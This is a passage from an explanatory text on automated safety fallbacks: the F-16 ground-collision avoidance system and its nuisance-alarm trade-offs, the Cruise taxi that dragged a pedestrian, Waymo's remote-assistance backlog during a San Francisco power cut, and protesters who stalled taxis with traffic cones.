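The manoeuvre is fixed. The aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. *F-16 Reference* describes how a test version did this from an inverted dive. The aircraft pushed its nose towards the sky, then rolled at 180 degrees per second and began the pull-up partway through the roll. Once the aircraft's flight path pointed above the terrain, the system announced "You got it!" and returned control to the pilot.

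A rough calculation shows why the trigger needs a prediction instead of a fixed altitude. Suppose the aircraft is upside down and diving at 250 m/s, at 30 degrees below the horizon. It loses 125 m of height during the second it takes to roll upright. Gravity uses up about 1 g of the pull, so the remaining 4 g bends the flight path into a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{v^2}{4g} = \frac{250^2}{4 \times 9.8} \approx 1{,}590 \text{ m}.$$

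The aircraft loses another $R(1 - \cos 30°) \approx 210$ m before it flies level, so the recovery takes about 340 m in total. From a 60-degree dive it would take about 1,000 m. A trigger fixed at an altitude of 1,000 m would interrupt much harmless low flying, and one fixed at 340 m would fire too late in the steeper dive.

### Why nuisance activations come first

The main limitation of earlier ground-warning systems was that they gave too many false alarms, according to *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998). The designers of Auto GCAS therefore gave preventing nuisance activations a higher priority than recovering the aircraft (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*).

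False alarms matter more here than in the earlier calculation, where a trigger was worthwhile even though 84 per cent of its alarms were false, because a pilot can turn the system off. If a sensitive trigger detects 95 per cent of dangers but annoyed pilots leave it on for only half of their flights, it protects them from fewer than half of the dangers, compared with 80 per cent for a trigger that detects 80 per cent and stays on.

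Auto GCAS limits nuisance activations mainly by waiting until the last instant at which a pull-up can still prevent a crash. By then, a pilot who was going to react would normally have done so. Waiting this long leaves almost no time to correct an error in the prediction. In a study of test pilots, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on manoeuvres that resembled what the pilots would have done themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

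Late activation also limits how much the pilot may interfere. The test team at first let pilots override the autopilot completely. An account from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the NASA engineer Mark Skoog as saying that a 0.3 s override could lose hundreds of feet of height. In the dive above, a 0.3 s delay alone would lose about 38 m, or 120 feet, and a push in the wrong direction would lose more. The team then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands during the manoeuvre. The pilot could still pull harder, or turn the system off with a switch on the control stick.

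The US Navy and Marine Corps have tested a similar system on older F/A-18s. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that it levels the wings, pulls up, and returns control at a safe altitude. One squadron made 16 flights over desert and mountains to check for false activations. Even if there were none, the formula for collision-free episodes shows that the false-activation rate could be as high as 17 per cent per flight. This figure doesn't take into account the squadrons' further flights.

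### How many aircraft has it saved?

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a 2 December 2026 report on Israel's plan to install the system, attributes this count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. The number of F-16s has not changed since 2022, when the U.S. Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

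Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft by hand. The F-22 version also activates based on a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, not on the terrain, so an activation does not prove that the aircraft would have hit the ground.

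A "save" is always a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, though some cases leave little doubt. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat-aircraft organisation, describes an F-16 that rolled upright and climbed after its student pilot had passed out. According to The Aviationist, such blackouts last 12 s on average and pilots need another 15 s to recover. The aircraft in the example would lose 1,500 m in the first 12 s alone. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind, but this is an estimate of its capability that the count of saves cannot confirm.

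### The Cruise accident

Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, which takes the aircraft away from the ground, the only obstacle the system is designed to avoid. A driverless taxi has to choose among several manoeuvres, and there may be people on any side of it.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and dragged them about 20 feet (6 m) at about 7 mph (11 km/h).

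Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in a November 2023 recall report that its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software responded to side collisions by pulling the car over out of traffic, but here the car should have stayed still.

The trigger for the fallback worked, because the taxi detected the collision. But the taxi chose the wrong manoeuvre because it had misclassified the collision. The check before moving also failed. One of the taxi's side cameras could see the pedestrian's legs the whole time, but the software did not keep track of a person there. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

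The failed check matters more than the misclassification. Software will sometimes misclassify a collision, but a taxi that has just hit a person and cannot locate them should not move, whatever the type of collision. Simulating the pull-over first would not have helped, because the model would not have included the pedestrian.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, such a collision could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a company would need about 30 million miles of ordinary driving without such a collision to show that it had reduced the rate. Staging the collision with a dummy would test the manoeuvre far more quickly.

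### When the whole fleet asks for help

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can fail when many vehicles use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo described the cause a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, and some cars waited a long time for an answer.

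Such delays can grow quickly. Suppose the remote workers can answer 200 requests a minute and 300 arrive. After ten minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits five minutes. If only 190 requests arrived each minute, there would be no lasting backlog. The fallback would therefore appear to work well in a test with one car, or with a fleet on an ordinary day.

Each car had a reasonable trigger, and standing still while waiting for an answer is usually safe. The weakness was a return rule that depended on a shared resource, so cars could delay each other without meeting, unlike robots that block one another in a corridor. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and would adapt them to its present scale. It also planned to tell its cars about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

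### Stopping a car with a traffic cone

People can also trigger a fallback on purpose. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel protested against driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on the taxis' bonnets. A taxi with a cone on it stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. The protests came shortly before a state regulator voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours.

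The protesters only had to know that an unexpected object on the car makes it stop, and that the car cannot remove the object. Each part of the fallback worked as a designer might want, because a car with something on its bonnet may have hit a person or have an obstructed sensor. A less sensitive trigger would make the protest harder but could let a car drive on after a real collision.

A remote worker could look through the car's cameras and, if the object on it is only a cone, move the car slowly out of traffic. The car would still stop just as readily, but for less time. This would be a better defence than random behaviour, which helps against an opponent who predicts where a robot will dodge but here would sometimes make the car drive off with an unknown object on it. However, if protesters put cones on many cars at once, the remote workers would face the same kind of queue as in the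 power cut.

Testers can look for such weaknesses before the public finds them. Srouji and colleagues asked their driver to spend ten minutes trying to crash the office robot. With braking alone, the driver caused 19 emergency stops and five collisions, a far higher collision rate than in the hour of ordinary driving. With the full system, there were three stops and no collisions. The trial didn't test whether a driver could deliberately keep the robot from moving.
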